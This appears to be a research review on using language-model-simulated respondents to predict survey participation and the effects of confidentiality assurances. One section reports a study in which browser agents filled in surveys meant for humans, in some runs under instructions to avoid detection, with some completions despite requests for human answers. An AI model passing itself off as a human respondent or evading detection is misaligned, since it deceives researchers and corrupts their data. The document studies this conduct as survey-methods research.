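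In most such studies, the model may have seen the human results during training. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* by registering their predictions before the human survey began. They built 1,271 personas from the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, each with answers to 258 questions, and had GPT-4.1 answer 22 questions that were new in 2026. Then 1,161 residents answered the same 22 questions.

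The rank correlation between predicted and actual average answers was 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For 14 of the 22 questions, the predicted average was within 0.10 of the real one on a scale from 0 to 1. Some predictions were far off. For example, the model predicted that 64% of people had opened a window in the past 24 hours, but only 37.5% had. When Bafna and colleagues split the human sample in half at random, the two halves ranked the questions almost identically (0.98), so the errors came from the simulation, not from noise in the survey.

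This is good evidence that a model can predict something about answers it has never seen. But the questions were about habits and opinions, and the study did not test whether the model could predict the effect of changing an invitation.

### Refusals and missing answers

People invited to a survey can decline, but simulation studies often leave refusals out. Fawaz and colleagues excluded refusals and blank answers. The short personas in the retirement study gave too few "don't know" answers.

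*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with the European Social Survey. The two questions that people most often declined asked for their position on the left-right scale (14.9% gave no answer) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2%). The study dropped both questions because at least one model always refused to answer them. This is weak evidence that models refuse as people do, since most people answered each question. The reasons may also differ, because people may decline to avoid embarrassment, whereas a model may decline because its developers trained it to avoid controversy.

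Refusing a whole survey is harder to simulate because the best personas are built from survey answers, which researchers have only for people who cooperated at least once. For the others, they may have a few facts from an address register, which produce the weakest kind of persona.

### The size of an experimental effect

The effect of an assurance is the difference between two groups, and a simulation can look realistic but get that difference wrong. In the German postal experiment, about 42% agreed without an assurance and 22% with one, an average of 32%. A simulation in which 32% agreed in both groups would match the average but show no effect. One in which 70% agreed without an assurance and 50% with one would put the average much too high but reproduce the 20-point effect.

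*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li, 2026), a separate project from SP-ABCBench, used three models to simulate an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Simulations with more realistic answers were only slightly better at estimating treatment effects. Choosing the model, prompt or population with the most realistic answers could even make the estimates worse. Two more experiments, with 20,785 participants, showed the same pattern.

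*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews evidence that language models also tend to overestimate behavioural effects. It discusses proposals to use them only for ranking options, which researchers would then test on people, but warns that such a ranking is coarser than it looks. This is a serious limit for confidentiality assurances, because the differences between wordings in real trials were often only one or two percentage points. A simulation could perhaps rule out a very bad wording, but it would be unlikely to identify the best of several sensible ones.

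### Promising simulated respondents that nobody will judge them

The closest thing to a confidentiality assurance in these studies is a promise not to judge the answers. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, used three models to simulate 5,441 respondents to a US election survey. Nine questions had one answer that was more socially acceptable than the others, such as favouring more public spending on health insurance. On average, all three models leaned further towards the acceptable answer than people did.

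The researchers then added a paragraph that asked for sincere answers and promised that "your responses will not be evaluated or judged". They measured the average gap between simulated and human answers, from 0 (no gap) to 1. The promise did not reliably help any of the models, and it made GPT-4.1-mini worse:

| Prompt given to GPT-4.1-mini | Average gap | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 0.198 | |
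| Promise not to judge, with a request for sincerity | 0.263 | +0.065 (+0.016 to +0.115) |
| Original questions, asking what "this respondent" would think | 0.155 | −0.043 (−0.082 to −0.004) |

Chapala and colleagues suggest that asking for sincerity may make the model treat the task as an evaluation, but they did not test this. Hippler and colleagues similarly argue that a promise nobody asked for makes people suspicious. However, the paragraph in the Chapala study did not mention who would see the answers, and it combined a promise with a plea for honesty, so either part could have caused the change.

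The gap may also reflect politics. On all nine questions, the acceptable answer was the one that left-leaning people gave more often. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, reports that AI estimates represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones. People also adjust their answers to look good, so the human answers are an imperfect standard too.

Question format may matter more than any promise of confidentiality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) found a large bias towards flattering answers when nine models rated statements about themselves on a scale. The bias was much smaller when the models had to choose between two about equally flattering statements.

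### Agents that fill in surveys for people

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, had three browser agents take an online survey about drones and privacy in February 2026. One version was the ordinary survey, one asked participants not to use AI, and one blocked copying and pasting. They told the agents to fill in the survey, and in some cases also gave them the user's opinion of new technology or told them to avoid detection. Each agent tried each version 30 times.

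| Agent | Ordinary survey | Survey that asked for human answers | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 17 of 30 completed | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Perplexity | 21 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The Gemini agent refused all 90 times because it concluded from the consent form that the survey needed authentic human answers. The request for human answers stopped Claude every time and Perplexity most of the time. The instruction to avoid detection backfired, cutting completions of the ordinary survey to 3 in 10 for Claude and 2 in 10 for Perplexity.

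Everyone in Xu and Malkin's experiment got a form stating that the researchers would record IP addresses, typing and clicks. Because the privacy wording did not vary, the experiment cannot show whether a confidentiality assurance would change what agents do.

Agents could still distort a trial of assurances with human participants. An agent that stops at the consent page looks like a person who refused. If the longer assurance also stressed that the study needed real people's opinions, some agents would drop out, and the researchers might conclude that the promise of confidentiality had deterred people.

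Agents probably weren't a problem in Xu and Malkin's own 2025 survey of 250 people, but participants' use of chatbots was. The researchers suspected that 8% of participants on Prolific, a site where people take studies for pay, had used one, compared with 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The suspected chatbot users were more comfortable with a drone filming them in their bedroom and less likely to support strict rules on data. They may have copied the model's opinions or just clicked carelessly, but either way the survey would have given a wrong estimate of how much people care about privacy.

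### Questionnaires put to the model itself

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases known from people, including social desirability bias. In the social desirability test, the model is told either that the answers are confidential or that they will be public. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models.

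The comparison is useful for studying candour, but it does not show whether a promise of confidentiality makes a model more willing to answer, and there appears to be no published test of that. It also compares confidentiality with publication, rather than with a prompt that mentions neither. A model that gives more flattering answers when they will be public might answer the same way whether or not the prompt promises confidentiality.

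### Why simulated and real respondents may differ

A simulated respondent loses no time by accepting a survey invitation and suffers no harm if its answers leak. This could explain why simulations fail to match actual return rates for questionnaires. It is a poor explanation for a mismatch with stated willingness to take part, because people who read about a hypothetical survey risk nothing either.

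**Tendency to agree.** Developers train chat models to be helpful, and helping with research is socially acceptable, so simulated people may accept most survey requests. If nearly all of them accept, a small effect of the assurance may not show up. The browser agents, however, completed only 63 of 270 surveys. They seem to have refused because an AI would be answering for a person, a reason a simulated person would not have.

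The explanation with the most direct support is that simulated respondents' answers vary too little. In Baltimore, the average variance of the answers was 0.06 among simulated respondents and 0.10 among people. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, found the same problem when six models stood in for security analysts. The models' answers clustered around the middle and showed less disagreement than the analysts' did. Only six analysts took part, but the researchers also compared the models with the results of published surveys. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, by Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), 13 models and 677 people rated how private various texts were. The models matched the average human rating better than they matched individuals.

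Too little variety can exaggerate an effect even if each simulated person reacts exactly as a real one would. Suppose willingness to take part follows a bell curve, and people accept if theirs is above a certain threshold. To produce the agreement rates in the German postal experiment, the leaflet has to lower everyone's willingness by 0.56 standard deviations:

- Among people, 42% accept without the leaflet and 22% with it.
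- If simulated people have the same average willingness and react just as strongly to the leaflet, but vary half as much, 34% accept without it and 6% with it.

The leaflet halves participation among people but cuts it by more than four fifths in the simulation. This may be one reason models overestimate effects.

A model's recall of published findings would normally make a simulation look more accurate than it is. But the findings on confidentiality assurances conflict, so recall could also cause a mismatch. A model may repeat the widespread advice that assurances raise response, even though the experiment it is supposed to match found the opposite. Asking the model what the experiment found would help to reveal recall, but a wrong answer would not rule it out.

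A model processes everything in its prompt, as Gemini's refusals illustrate, so a simulation may show how careful readers would react. The simulated effect of an assurance would then be larger than the effect in a real mailing, where many people skip the text.

These tendencies can offset each other, because a habit of agreeing shrinks the effect of an assurance, while close reading and too little variety enlarge it. A simulation could therefore match the human effect by chance and fail on another topic. Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have different weaknesses.

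### A fair test

A fair test would use the same letters for people and models, and fix the models' predictions before anyone knew the human result. It could work like this:

1. The researchers write invitations to two real surveys, one on a harmless topic such as local transport and one on a sensitive topic such as debt. Each comes with and without a confidentiality assurance, which makes four letters. If the law requires a privacy notice, it goes at the start of every questionnaire, and only the invitation varies.
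2. They draw a random sample from an address register and assign the letters at random. The register provides the same basic facts about people who reply and people who don't.
3. They build a simulated respondent for everyone in the sample and show it the letter itself, without any comment on its contents.
4. They register the model, the prompts and the predicted participation rates, as Bafna and colleagues did, and turn off the model's access to the internet.
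5. Only then do they post the letters. They record who agrees and who returns the questionnaire.
6. A separate group of people reads the same letters as hypothetical invitations and says whether they would take part.

Crossing the topics with the assurance would show whether a model treats every mention of data as a warning. The hypothetical invitations would show whether a mismatch comes from simulation or from the usual gap between what people say and do.

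The human part would have to be much larger than the German experiments. If about 30% of people responded, the researchers would need about 1,300 people per letter, or 5,200 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect within one topic. If the assurance lowered participation by five points for the harmless survey and raised it by five for the sensitive one, about 650 people per letter would be enough to detect the difference in its effect between the topics.

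Recruiting by post would also keep out most automated respondents. Pew Research Center estimates that someone with five bot accounts could earn $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join. A member of Pew's own panel, who can't open extra accounts, could earn only $22 a month by using AI to answer its surveys.

The scoring should compare all four participation rates and the two effects with the human results and their margins of error. The simulation should also be more accurate than two simpler methods: predicting that assurances make no difference, and asking the model for an estimate without any personas. The researchers could split the human sample in half at random, as Bafna and colleagues did, to see how well one half predicts the other, since a simulation can't be expected to do much better than that.

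With only one pair of topics, a model could still do well by chance. Repeating the hypothetical part with ten or more topics would show whether the model can distinguish surveys that an assurance helps from those it harms. Varying the order of the answer options would also be a useful check, because *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes research in which models' survey answers changed with the order and labels of the options.
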